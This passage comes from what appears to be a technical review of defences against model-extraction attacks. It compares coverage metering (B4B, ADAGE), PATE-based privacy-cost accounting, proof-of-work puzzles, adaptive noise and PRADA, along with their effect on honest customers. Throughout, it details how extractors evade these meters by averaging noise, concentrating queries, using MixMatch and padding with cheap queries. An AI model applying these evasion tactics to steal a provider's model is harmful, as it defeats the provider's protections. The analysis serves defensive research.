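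These results provide little evidence about whether cumulative sensitivity is a good estimate of leakage. QUEEN alters every answer outside the sensitive regions from the first query, regardless of the user's history, so the collapse of direct copying can't be credited to the running total alone. In one CIFAR-10 attack, raising the threshold above 50% made no further difference, which suggests that the 50,000 queries never covered more than about half of any class's sensitive region.

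### Does filling more of the space mean learning more?

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) tests this most directly. It adapts B4B's idea to graph neural networks, models that make predictions about linked items such as research papers or members of a social network. The provider divides its training graph into communities, groups with more links inside than outside, and counts how many of them a user's queries have reached. *ADAGE* compares a thief who drew queries at random from across the graph with one who chose items similar to each other. The random queries produced a better copy, in both accuracy and fidelity, for all three kinds of output tested.

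Coverage therefore tracks learning when the goal is to copy the whole model, which is also how the experiment measured success. It tracks learning much less closely when an extractor wants one narrow skill. Someone who only wants to copy how B4B's encoder handles pictures like those in CIFAR-10 could send 50,000 of them, fill less than 30% of the buckets and receive answers with almost no noise. Each new picture could still improve the copy, since an encoder gives different representations to different inputs in the same bucket, but measured coverage doesn't rise when a picture lands in a bucket that is already filled. Dubiński and colleagues define the adversary as someone who wants the encoder's overall functionality, and they treat learning local, task-specific behaviour as ordinary use. A provider whose most valuable asset is one specialised skill would need a different definition of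 the adversary.

Kesarwani and colleagues' boxes have a similar weakness, because their formula weights each class by its frequency. In a tax model with 51 equally common classes, a user who had fully extracted the rules for one class would have a status of about 2%. QUEEN handles this better in principle, since it keeps a separate total for each class and would react to a user who concentrated on one. But it would also react to an honest veterinary service that sent only pictures of dogs.

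The opposite case is an honest user with diverse tasks, such as a stock-photo library that wants representations of its whole catalogue. Its queries would fill B4B's buckets much as an ImageNet thief's do. The honest customer and the thief in the B4B experiments differ in the variety of their pictures, so the experiments show that B4B separates narrow users from broad ones. Whether that separates honest users from thieves depends on the provider's customers. A subset of ImageNet with 118 dog breeds filled more buckets than CIFAR-10 but fewer than the full collection. Xu and colleagues accept that ADAGE may penalize customers with highly diverse queries more heavily, but they consider such customers rare, since someone looking for fraud, for example, typically works within one region of a graph.

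Measuring coverage has one advantage over looking for strange inputs, because it does not assume that attackers send data unlike the model's training data. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, 2025) criticises most existing defences for making this assumption. B4B and ADAGE avoid it, since an ordinary picture fills a bucket just as an odd one does. QUEEN is more exposed to the criticism because it always alters answers to unusual queries but gives true answers to typical ones until the user reaches the threshold.

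### Attacks on coverage measures

An attacker who knows that the provider is counting regions can try to stay within a few of them. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew all the communities in ADAGE's training graph and took most queries from the same one. In a test where the model returned representations, this attacker's copy was 55.2% accurate, compared with 32.0% for an attacker without that knowledge and 87.3% for one facing no defence. Knowing the communities therefore recovered about 23 of the 55 percentage points of accuracy that the defence had removed, but the attacker still lost accuracy by leaving most of the graph unexplored.

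An attacker can also exploit repetition, because sending the same query again never increases coverage. If the provider adds fresh noise each time, the attacker can average it away, as in the repeated-query attack on the spam filter. Against ADAGE, repeating each query up to 200 times made little difference, and even with 2,000 repetitions the copy remained about 14 percentage points less accurate than one made without the defence. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the same noise whenever a query is repeated, which would make averaging exact repeats useless.

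The attacker can also try to undo the provider's changes to the answers. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to recognise how a provider has altered an encoder's representations and another to restore them, which raised the accuracy of stolen encoders by up to 24.63%. Ren and colleagues tested it against simpler alterations such as rounding and added noise, but not against B4B, whose noise changes as the user's coverage grows.

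Finally, coverage starts at zero for everyone. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) criticises ADAGE for needing a history of queries before its defence works, which leaves early answers exposed. Judging by B4B's figures, this matters. Without the defence, doubling the number of ImageNet queries from 50,000 to 100,000 improved the stolen encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 percentage points and slightly reduced it on SVHN, so the thief had already learned most of what those queries could teach. With the defence, a thief who stopped at 50,000 got a much better copy for CIFAR-10 than one who continued, because the later answers were so noisy. A careful thief would stop even earlier, before the noise becomes noticeable, or keep only the answers from before that point. A provider choosing β most needs to know how good that copy would be, but the experiment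 didn't measure this because it tested only 50,000 and 100,000 queries.

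## Can privacy accounting price what each answer gives away?

To measure coverage, a provider has to record which regions each user's queries have reached. Dziedzic and colleagues need only a running total of each answer's privacy loss. This measure comes from PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for training models on sensitive records, such as medical files, without exposing them.

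### How a vote sets the price

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version of PATE that the defence uses. The provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. When a query arrives, every teacher votes for a label. PATE adds random noise to each label's vote count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A new model, called the student, learns from the released labels.

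Each training record belongs to only one teacher, so adding or removing a record can change at most one vote. When nearly all the teachers agree, one vote makes no practical difference, so the answer reveals almost nothing about any single record. When the teachers disagree, one vote can change the result, so the answer can reveal more about a single record.

The calculation starts with q, an upper bound on the probability that the noise changes the winning label:

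q = ½ × Σ erfc((n_top − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n_top is the number of votes for the leading label, nᵢ is the number for label i, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The sum runs over every label except the leader. Each term uses the same erfc function as QUEEN and is the chance that noise pushes label i past the leader, so a label far behind adds almost nothing to the sum.

For MNIST, Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and σ = 10. If 240 teachers read a digit as 7 and the other ten read it as 1, q is smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰ and stays negligible even after one teacher switches. If 100 teachers vote for 4, 90 for 9 and 60 for 7, q is about 24% because 9 is only ten votes behind. It rises to about 29% when one teacher switches from 4 to 9. A single training record could cause that switch, so someone who sees the released label learns a little about the record.

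PATE converts q into a privacy loss (ε) that approaches zero as q does. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) uses a different measure of what an answer reveals about individual records, and also proves that an answer reveals less when the teachers agree more strongly.

Dziedzic and colleagues treat the extractor's copy as the student, since both learn from answers to queries. But they use the teachers only to calculate the privacy loss from each answer. The provider returns the original model's answer without noise, so honest customers lose no accuracy, and adds the privacy loss to the user's total. As the total moves away from what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries, the user has to solve harder computational puzzles.

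Keeping one number per user takes almost no storage, but every query also has to go through the teachers. With 250 teachers, the privacy calculation increased the time to label 64 SVHN images from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. For CIFAR-10, with 50 teachers, the time rose from 0.25 to 1.03 seconds.

The totals are not privacy guarantees, because the provider in the extraction defence releases answers without PATE's noise. They serve only to meter how much the answers give away. An ordinary MNIST user in the experiments reached ε = 2,576, and a guarantee at that level would still allow one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor with more than 1,100 digits. Papernot and colleagues, who do release noisy labels, trained useful student models at an ε of around 1 or 2.

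### What ordinary and unfamiliar queries cost

Dziedzic and colleagues compared an ordinary user, who sent randomly chosen in-distribution queries, with several extractors. One extractor sent random pictures unrelated to the model's task. These came from ImageNet for MNIST and SVHN, and from CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes, for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Queries sent | Number | Total privacy cost | Cost per query | Copy's accuracy |
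|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10,000 | 2,576 | 0.26 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | ImageNet | 10,000 | 5,301 | 0.53 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 24,000 | 7,918 | 0.33 | 95.6% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 24,000 | 15,656 | 0.65 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 9,000 | 25,147 | 2.79 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 29,584 | 3.29 | 64.0% |

On MNIST and SVHN, privacy accounting assigned an unrelated picture about twice the privacy loss of an ordinary query. This makes sense, because teacher models trained on digits are unlikely to agree on a label for a photograph of a boat. On CIFAR-10, the loss was only 18% higher for unrelated pictures.

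The gap is probably small mainly because the CIFAR-10 teachers often disagreed about ordinary pictures too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 50 teachers had only 1,000. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and no other data, it was about 73% accurate. Teachers about that accurate would disagree about many ordinary pictures.

PATE's noise also sets a ceiling on the price. The bounds proved by Papernot and colleagues imply that a single answer, accounted for separately, can cost no more than

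1/σ² + 2 × √ln(1/δ) / σ

where δ is a small allowance for the chance that the privacy bound fails. With δ = 0.00001, the value they used for MNIST, the ceiling is 0.69 when σ = 10 and 3.64 when σ = 2, the setting Dziedzic and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The published totals fit this calculation. In the DataFree attack, a network invents the queries, and most look like noise. Its 20 million queries to the CIFAR-10 model cost an average of 3.57 each, just below the ceiling.

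An ordinary CIFAR-10 query had a privacy cost of 2.79, more than three-quarters of the maximum. Under these settings, no user could accumulate privacy cost more than about 1.3 times as fast as an ordinary user, no matter how strange their queries were. On MNIST, the limit was about 2.7 times.

A variant of PATE widened the gap. It replaces trained teachers with the training images that the finished model represents most similarly to the query, and uses their true labels as votes. The total privacy loss was 15.9 for 30,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 queries and 146 for 30,000 CIFAR-100 queries, about nine times as much. On MNIST the ratio was about 11. These votes agree more often on ordinary pictures than the votes of weak teachers do, probably because the model that groups the images is right more than 95% of the time.

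Dziedzic and colleagues also tested simpler measures, including the entropy of the original model's confidence values. Computing entropy took no measurable extra time, and it separated the users as clearly as privacy cost did, by a factor of more than 100 on MNIST. They preferred privacy cost because calculating it requires the training data, whereas a user who receives confidence values can calculate the entropy.

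These ratios show that privacy cost can pick out unfamiliar queries, but not that it measures how much a user has learned. The ImageNet pictures had twice the privacy cost of ordinary MNIST queries but produced an almost identical copy. On SVHN, two versions of the same attack each sent 24,000 ImageNet pictures. Choosing them at random had a privacy cost of 15,656 and produced a copy that was 92.5% accurate, while choosing them by a learned strategy had a similar cost of 15,195 but produced a copy that was only 43.9% accurate.

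### MixMatch pays the ordinary price

The hardest case for the measure is MixMatch, which also learns from unlabeled images. Its queries were chosen at random from in-distribution data, just like the ordinary user's, so both scored almost exactly the same per answer, about 2.8 units on CIFAR-10.

| Model (accuracy) | Ordinary user's copy | Privacy cost | MixMatch copy, 8,000 queries | Privacy cost |
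|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.4%) | 98.4% | 2,576 | 99.5% | 2,047 |
| SVHN (96.2%) | 95.6% | 7,918 | 97.2% | 2,629 |
| CIFAR-10 (95.6%) | 65.7% | 25,147 | 91.7% | 22,378 |

MixMatch produced the better copy on all three datasets at a lower total cost. The difference was largest on CIFAR-10, where its copy came within 4 percentage points of the original.

The attack extends a small set of labels to images the provider never sees, without any more queries. For each unlabeled image, the half-trained copy makes predictions for several flipped and cropped versions. The attacker averages these predictions, sharpens the average by raising the probability of the most likely label, and uses the result as a provisional label. The attacker then blends pairs of images and their labels and trains the copy on the blends.

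Jagielski and colleagues measured how much the unlabeled images contribute by comparing MixMatch with training on the answered queries alone. They generously gave the attacker all of CIFAR-10's training images without their labels. The original model was 95.75% accurate.

| Queries | Copy from answered queries alone | Copy with unlabeled images as well |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.4% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | 90.6% |
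| 4,000 | 86.5% | 93.3% |

With 250 queries, the unlabeled images raised the copy's accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points. A provider would have had no reason to meter the two attackers differently, since both sent images from the same collection and received the same kind of answer.

### How few bits a copy needs

A label chosen from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. The 8,000 labels that MixMatch received on CIFAR-10 held at most 26,575 bits, or about 3.3 kilobytes. They held less in practice, because an attacker can often guess the label. If a half-trained copy's predictions are well calibrated and give one class a 90% probability, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other nine, seeing the label provides only about 0.79 bits on average.

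The MNIST network's 431,080 parameters take up about 1.7 megabytes, roughly 500 times the most that 8,000 labels can hold. Yet MixMatch used 8,000 labels from the network to make a copy slightly more accurate than the original. With only 100 labels, which hold at most 42 bytes, it made a copy that was 98.0% accurate.

The attacker can't have recovered the original model's parameters from so little information, but it didn't need them. A classifier can learn much of the necessary structure from the images alone, such as which shapes tend to occur together and which pictures resemble each other. The attacker needs the provider mainly to label groups of pictures, such as "cat", and to settle doubtful cases.

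*Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested this by training copies on CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of label: the original model's full confidence values, its top label alone, and the true labels. The copies were nearly equally accurate, and they learned at about the same speed when the attacker had 30% of the training images, so the model's answers helped little more than labels from any other source. Confidence values did help somewhat when the attacker had few suitable images and sent pictures very different from the training data.

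Such labels can be cheap. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* uses Amazon's 2024 price of 4 cents per image, or $320 for 8,000 labels, but notes that medical images are likely to cost much more to label. Each answer from a hospital's diagnostic model could therefore save an extractor a lot of money, even when the model's teachers all agree and the privacy loss is close to zero.

### Why low-cost answers can be so useful

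In *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) justify using privacy cost by arguing that a model's predictions reveal information extracted from its training set, which makes copying the model easier than training one from raw data. Predictions do reveal this information, but differential privacy measures only part of it. It limits what an answer reveals about any individual record while allowing a student model to learn patterns that many records share. For example, the student may learn what cats generally look like, but not whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Someone copying the model needs the general patterns, and can learn most of them from answers with a low privacy cost.

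Papernot and colleagues designed PATE to train accurate students with as little privacy loss as possible, and they found that the two aims often coincide. When more of the teachers agree on an answer, it causes less privacy loss and is more likely to be correct. They therefore built a version that refuses to answer when too few teachers agree.

On SVHN, the original PATE answered 500 queries with a privacy loss of 5.04 and produced a student with 82.7% accuracy. The newer version answered 3,098 queries with a slightly lower loss, 4.96, and its student reached 91.6%. Some of the reduction in loss per query came from a different kind of noise. This is a clear success for someone training a private student, but if a provider uses the same figure to detect copying, a user can learn much more without raising the leakage estimate.

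An answer that uses little of the privacy budget isn't always useful, since the copy may already predict it. Papernot and colleagues also tested a system that compares the teachers' votes with the student's own predictions and uses most of its privacy budget where they differ. A provider can't make this comparison without the user's copy, but an extractor can use its copy to avoid queries whose answers the copy already predicts. Choosing queries only because they use little privacy budget is less effective, and in tests by Dziedzic and colleagues it usually made the copy worse.

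### What a privacy budget would stop

Dziedzic and colleagues claim that no attacker gets a better trade-off between the copy's accuracy and the privacy cost of the queries than a user with in-distribution data. Their results broadly support this for attackers who have only unrelated or synthetic pictures. On CIFAR-10, one such attacker used 30,000 CIFAR-100 pictures to make a copy with 87.8% accuracy, at a privacy cost of 98,355. DataFree reached 87.15% at a privacy cost of about 71 million.

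MixMatch is an exception unless "a user with in-distribution data" includes someone who also trains with MixMatch. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that copies made with MixMatch were much better and cost less, but point out that an attacker may be unable to collect the unlabeled images. Whether that protects a provider depends on the subject, since photographs of cats are much easier to find online than scans of a rare disease.

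An extractor who does have suitable images can behave exactly like an ordinary customer. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* argues that no defence can stop such an extractor without making the model less useful on the data it was built for. Raising the price of in-distribution queries would affect every customer who sends them. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest charging money according to privacy cost as an alternative to computational puzzles, but this extractor would pay the normal rate.

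Privacy cost varies little among in-distribution queries, so a user's total is roughly proportional to the number of such queries they send. For users who send in-distribution queries, a leakage budget based on privacy cost works much like a query cap. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 700 units would stop an ordinary customer after about 250 queries, which is also the number Jagielski and colleagues needed to make a copy with 88% accuracy.

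## How should limits tighten as a user's estimate rises?

A provider can respond to a rising leakage estimate in five main ways, which differ in what they cost an honest customer.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Effect on an extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model's owner | None until the owner acts | None until the owner acts |
| Raise the price | Money | Worth paying while the copy is worth more |
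| Demand computation | Time and electricity | The same, in larger amounts |
| Add noise to the answers | Accuracy | A worse copy |
| Refuse to answer | The service | No new answers, but the old ones remain useful |

A warning does the least harm, so the provider can issue it on weak evidence, but someone then has to investigate. Noise can do the most harm, because customers may not notice a wrong label and may act on it, whereas they can complain if they are refused an answer. Dziedzic and colleagues tested requiring extra computation from users, but not charging higher prices, which they suggest as an alternative.

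### Why constant noise fails

An extractor can average out fresh random noise by repeating a query, as the attack on the spam filter showed. Averaging r replies divides the typical error by √r, so if the provider doubles the noise, the extractor can restore its precision by sending four times as many queries, while the honest customer's error doubles.

Labels have the same weakness. If a provider flips a yes-or-no answer 16% of the time, the majority of nine answers to the same question is still right more than 99% of the time.

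The extractor doesn't need to know how much noise the provider adds. In the attack by Yan and colleagues, the extractor first sends each query twice and tests which common noise distribution the replies fit. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true answer and keeps doubling the number of repetitions until the interval is narrow enough.

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of attack on three logistic regression models protected by BDPL, a defence that flips labels near the decision boundary with a fixed probability. The copies matched the originals 61% to 67% of the time with 1,000 queries, and all three reached 88% with 20,000.

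Even if repeated queries get the same noise, as Xu and colleagues suggest, an extractor can average it out by changing each query slightly. For a logistic regression that returns probabilities, the extractor doesn't need similar queries. Each answer gives one noisy equation in the model's parameters, so fitting the parameters to many different equations also averages out the noise.

Li and colleagues propose assigning queries to random groups and giving each group a different, unpredictable amount of noise. Varying the amount isn't enough by itself, because independent errors of different sizes still cancel when averaged. Correlated errors cancel only partly, so if every pair has a correlation of 0.25, the typical error never falls below half that of a single reply, however many replies the extractor averages.

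### Noise that grows with leakage

Yan and colleagues instead increase the noise as their leakage estimate rises. The provider sets a total privacy budget ε and a leakage threshold L_t. Before each answer, it calculates an allowance ε_i from the user's leakage so far, L_i. A smaller allowance means more noise. They wanted the allowance to fall slowly at first and then faster, so they chose a curve shaped like a parabola on its side:

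ε_i = √(p × (L_t − L_i))

The constant p sets the height of the curve. Yan and colleagues choose it so that the area under the curve between zero leakage and the threshold equals the total budget. That area is ⅔ × √p × L_t^(3/2), and setting it equal to ε gives

p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

In their example, L_t = 10 and ε = 20/3, so p = 0.1. The allowance then determines how often BDPL returns the true label for a query near the boundary:

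| Share of the threshold used | Allowance (ε_i) | Chance of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

The derivation has a gap, because the area under the curve counts one allowance per unit of leakage, but the provider uses one per query. The two totals are close only if each query leaks about one unit. In the example, ten queries use a total of 7.1 units of privacy budget if each leaks one unit, slightly more than the intended 6.7. A hundred queries use a total of 67 if each leaks a tenth of a unit. If a query leaks nothing, the allowance stays the same, so a user who sends only such queries can use privacy budget without limit.

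The published algorithm closes the gap by subtracting the allowances already used and recalculating p from the remaining budget before each answer. At zero leakage, each answer then uses 1.5/L_t of what remains, or 15% in the example, and this share shrinks as leakage rises. The total therefore cannot exceed 6.7.

This also limits what an extractor can gain by averaging. If each answer has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation inversely proportional to its allowance, the precision of the best weighted average depends on the sum of the squared allowances. That sum can't exceed the square of the total budget, so averaging any number of repeated answers is no more precise than a single answer that uses the whole budget. In the example, if leakage stays at zero, endless repetition reduces the error of the first answer by only about half.

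However, the extra step brings back the query cap that metering was supposed to replace. Even if a user's queries add nothing to the leakage estimate, the allowance still falls from 1.0 to 0.20 after ten answers and to 0.04 after twenty. A larger L_t slows the decline, but the rate then depends on the unit of leakage. If the provider measured leakage as a fraction of the whole model and set L_t to 1, the allowance for the first answer would be one and a half times the entire budget.

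Yan and colleagues tested the rule on logistic regression models and neural networks, using four datasets with between 5 and 112 features. The attack's copies stayed above 80% in both accuracy and agreement with the original when the service used BDPL with fixed noise, and also when it rounded its confidence values to two decimals. The adaptive rule kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, which is close to guessing for a model with two equally common classes.

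They also measured the protected model's accuracy after 20,000 queries. It ranged from about 84% with the smallest privacy budgets to about 96% with the largest, and varying the leakage threshold gave a similar range. These figures are surprisingly high for a total budget of 1.0, one of the settings tested. That budget averages 0.00005 per answer, at which BDPL's labels are almost random. Accuracy probably stays high because BDPL changes only answers near the decision boundary, so clear cases remain correct. If so, the errors are concentrated in borderline cases, which the average accuracy doesn't show. A bank using such a model would get reliable answers about obvious loan applications and nearly random answers about borderline ones, where it most needs the model.

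Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence mainly slows extraction, and that it performs worse on models with many features.

### Paying with computation

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged and make users solve a puzzle before receiving them. The puzzle comes from Hashcash, which Back (2002) describes as a way to limit abuse of free resources such as email.

The provider sends a string, and the user looks for a suffix to add to it. A hash function turns the combined string into a sequence of bits that looks random, and the suffix is a solution if the sequence starts with at least k zeros. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so the user needs 2^k attempts on average. The provider can check a solution by computing one hash.

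Dziedzic and colleagues count zeros in individual bits to control the solving time more finely, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. The original program counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, which stand for four bits each, so each extra zero multiplied the work by 16. A puzzle with five hexadecimal zeros usually took less than a second, while one with seven could take 511 seconds. Solving time still depends on luck, and about one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average.

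They set the difficulty in three steps:

1. A model fitted to ordinary users' records predicts the total privacy cost of an ordinary user after the same number of queries.
2. The provider takes the absolute difference x between that prediction and the user's actual total, and calculates the puzzle time from a^x, with a = 1.0075.
3. A second model converts the time into a number of zeros.

With a = 1.0075, the time doubles whenever x grows by about 93 units. On MNIST, a query from ImageNet scored about 0.27 units higher than an ordinary one, so the time would double roughly every 340 queries for an extractor sending only ImageNet pictures.

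The effect on running times was large:

| Model | Queries | Number | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Extra seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | ImageNet | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | DataFree | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 0.001 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 1.4 |
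| SVHN | DataFree | 2 million | 68,355 | 330,769 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 0.13 |

Ordinary users waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the twofold limit Dziedzic and colleagues had set. Attacks that used unrelated pictures took 40 to 290 times as long. The MixMatch attack, whose estimated privacy loss is about the same as an ordinary user's, took only 3% to 24% longer.

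These times can't come from the exponential formula alone. The ImageNet extractor on MNIST finished 2,725 units above the ordinary user, and 1.0075^2,725 is about 700 million. On SVHN the difference was 7,738 units, which should have produced a far longer delay, but the extra time per query was shorter. The paper describes no scale factor or maximum that would explain the mismatch.

The DataFree results suggest that puzzle difficulty had a maximum. DataFree's total privacy cost was about 1.4 million on MNIST and 71 million on CIFAR-10, yet the puzzles added 0.13 seconds per query on all three models, as they would if every puzzle had reached the same maximum difficulty. The added time per query was lower than for the ImageNet extractor, possibly because DataFree sent its queries in larger batches, with one puzzle for each batch.

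Other results by the same researchers show no such maximum. When they measured privacy cost with the variant of PATE that uses similar training images as votes, DataFree's time on MNIST rose to about 35 years (1.1 billion seconds) instead of about three days. A provider using this defence therefore has to choose the scale and any maximum itself, and those choices could matter more than the choice of meter.

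### What the puzzles cost in practice

A large increase in running time can still be cheap for an extractor. The puzzles added 5.9 hours to the ImageNet attack on MNIST. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, they added about 30 cents to the cost of getting 10,000 answers. Buying 10,000 labels at the 4 cents each quoted in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* would cost $400. The provider could make the puzzles much harder, but an honest customer with unusual images would have to solve them too.

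An extractor can also divide the puzzles among many computers, but customers with slow hardware can't. Dziedzic and colleagues list how to set the difficulty independently of hardware as an open problem. One alternative, proof of elapsed time, makes the user's processor wait instead of compute, but it requires special secure instructions. *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model* proposes another method that avoids repeated heavy calculation, partly to save electricity.

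The formula also penalises honest customers whose queries differ slightly from the average, because x is a difference between totals, so it grows with use. On MNIST, a customer whose queries reveal an estimated 1% more than ordinary ones would be 26 units above the prediction after 10,000 queries, which multiplies the puzzle time by 1.2. After 100,000 queries, it would be multiplied by nearly 7. Dividing the difference by the number of queries would remove this effect, but it would also let an extractor hide a burst of unusual queries behind a long history of ordinary ones.

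Taking the absolute difference also has the odd effect of slowing down users who leak less than expected. In the MNIST tests, the Jacobian attack, which makes small changes to a few real images, had a lower total privacy cost than the ordinary user (2,422 against 2,576) but took longer to run (91.1 seconds against 83.9). Counting only costs above the prediction would fix this.

### A hard threshold or a smooth curve

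With a hard threshold, the provider gives users full service until their leakage estimate reaches a set value, then refuses further queries. This rule is easy to explain to customers, but an estimation error of 8 or 9 percentage points, like Monitor's in the spam-filter test, could decide whether a user near the threshold keeps access.

A smooth curve reduces the effect of such errors, but how much depends on its shape. In the example with L_t = 10, raising the leakage estimate from 50% to 59% of the threshold lowers the allowance only from 0.71 to 0.64, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the allowance from 0.32 to 0.10. Errors therefore have little effect on the square-root curve at first, but near the end it behaves much like a hard threshold. B4B's exponential noise also rises most steeply at high coverage.

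Starting gently protects new customers, but gives extractors their most accurate answers first. Yan and colleagues found that extraction initially progressed faster under their rule for this reason. A provider therefore has to set the limits for low estimates based on how good a copy those early answers could produce. It can reserve the limits for high estimates for customers whose use it has already questioned, and warn the owner well before adding noise or refusing queries.

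### Whether a budget can refill

An ordinary rate limit can reset every hour because it protects server capacity, which becomes available again. Information a user has learned does not expire, so if a provider restores the full leakage budget every month, an extractor that needs ten budgets' worth of answers can save each month's answers and finish in ten months.

Yan and colleagues' rule never restores the budget, so every customer who stays long enough will eventually receive almost pure noise near the decision boundary, which few businesses would pay for. Refilling the budget makes more sense when the model loses value over time. If a provider expects a copy to be obsolete after two years, it could release one budget gradually over that period. Replacing the model with a new version is a weaker reason for a full reset, because the two versions may give the same answer to most queries,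 in which case a copy of the old one is already a good start on copying the new one.

The proof-of-work defence also refills a user's budget, though less obviously. Its difficulty depends on how far a user's total privacy cost is from the expected total, so a query with a lower privacy cost than expected brings a user with a high total closer to it. On MNIST, an image on which nearly all the teachers agree has almost no privacy cost, compared with an expected 0.26 units. Sending one such image could therefore offset almost all of the extra privacy cost of an ImageNet query. An extractor could keep its puzzles easy by adding these images, roughly doubling its number of queries, if it could find enough of them. They would probably be scarce, because privacy cost varies little among in-distribution queries. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an extractor that mixed ordinary and unrelated images.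 It had a lower privacy cost and made a more accurate copy than one sending only unrelated images, but its copy was still much worse than one made from ordinary queries alone.

A permanent budget is easier to justify when the meter doesn't count what a user has already learned. Under B4B, a customer who keeps sending similar photographs soon stops filling new buckets and can continue indefinitely without a refill. A budget based on privacy cost works more like a query cap. A fixed budget of this kind would eventually cut off every regular customer. If it grew with ordinary use instead, it would never stop an extractor who sends ordinary queries.

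## What happens to honest customers who use a model heavily?

Leakage estimates rise for honest customers as well as for extractors. Most customers send too few queries for this to matter. The customers most at risk are those who send very many queries or whose queries are unlike anyone else's.

An evaluator who compares models on test sets sends thousands of varied questions and rarely repeats one. An extractor might well choose the same queries, which would give a surrogate model examples from every part of the input space. These queries would quickly fill B4B's buckets for either user.

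A reseller builds a product on the model and forwards its customers' requests through one account. Each customer may stay within a few regions, but together they cover most of the space, so coverage and surrogate estimates both rise.

Researchers who look for a model's failures send unusual inputs, which have a high privacy cost. Extreme values also inflate the box measure of Kesarwani and colleagues. Two inputs at opposite corners of a leaf produce a box that fills the leaf, so two queries are enough to reach that leaf's maximum.

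A firm that labels a large dataset sends ordinary inputs in bulk. Its privacy loss per query is normal, but the total will exceed any fixed budget. A surrogate trained on the answers the firm receives will also become accurate, because those answers supply the same labelled examples an extractor would want. The provider can't tell from the traffic whether the firm is an ordinary customer using the labels to sort its photo archive or an extractor training a classifier on them without permission.

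### How experiments represent honest use

*D-ADD* (2025) points out that defences typically assume honest queries strictly follow the distribution of the training data, and that they lack an explicit way to handle queries that don't. Dziedzic and colleagues make this assumption when they calibrate their puzzles. The puzzles also get harder for customers whose queries leak less information than expected.

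They suggest replacing the single baseline with upper and lower bounds if honest users differ substantially. This could work on MNIST, where unrelated pictures had about twice the privacy cost of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only 18%, so if honest customers varied by 20%, a range wide enough to cover them would also include an extractor who sent unrelated pictures.

Monitors that measure coverage have a similar gap in their evidence. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) note in *PRADA* that nobody had evaluated the false alarm rate of the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues. Juuti and colleagues suspect the rate is high, because a legitimate client can also explore large areas of the input space.

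### The false positive rates of PRADA and VarDetect

PRADA keeps a set of each client's earlier queries and measures how far each new query is from the nearest one in the set with the same predicted label. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to follow a bell curve. An extractor's distances should bunch together, because many attacks create new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA runs a standard test of how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

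The researchers simulated 30 honest clients that each sent 6,000 images to a classifier of digits or road signs. The images came from the model's own dataset, came from a similar dataset, or consisted of random pixels. The researchers divided each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted a chunk as a false positive if it contained at least one alarm.

At the thresholds they selected, the digit classifier produced no false positives. The results for road signs depended on the threshold:

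| Threshold | Chunks with a false alarm | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.0% | 3 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.6% | 3 of 4 |
| 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of honest traffic | 4 of 4 |

The traffic missing from the last row simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. These photographs resemble each other closely, so the distances between them don't follow a bell curve, and at a threshold of 0.94 they set off many false alarms. A carmaker is an obvious customer for a road-sign classifier. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA perhaps can't be deployed reliably in every scenario.

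A rate per chunk also understates the risk to a client. If each chunk independently had a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, 51% of clients would have at least one within 6,000 queries. The alarms were probably concentrated among fewer clients than that, but the paper gives no rate per client.

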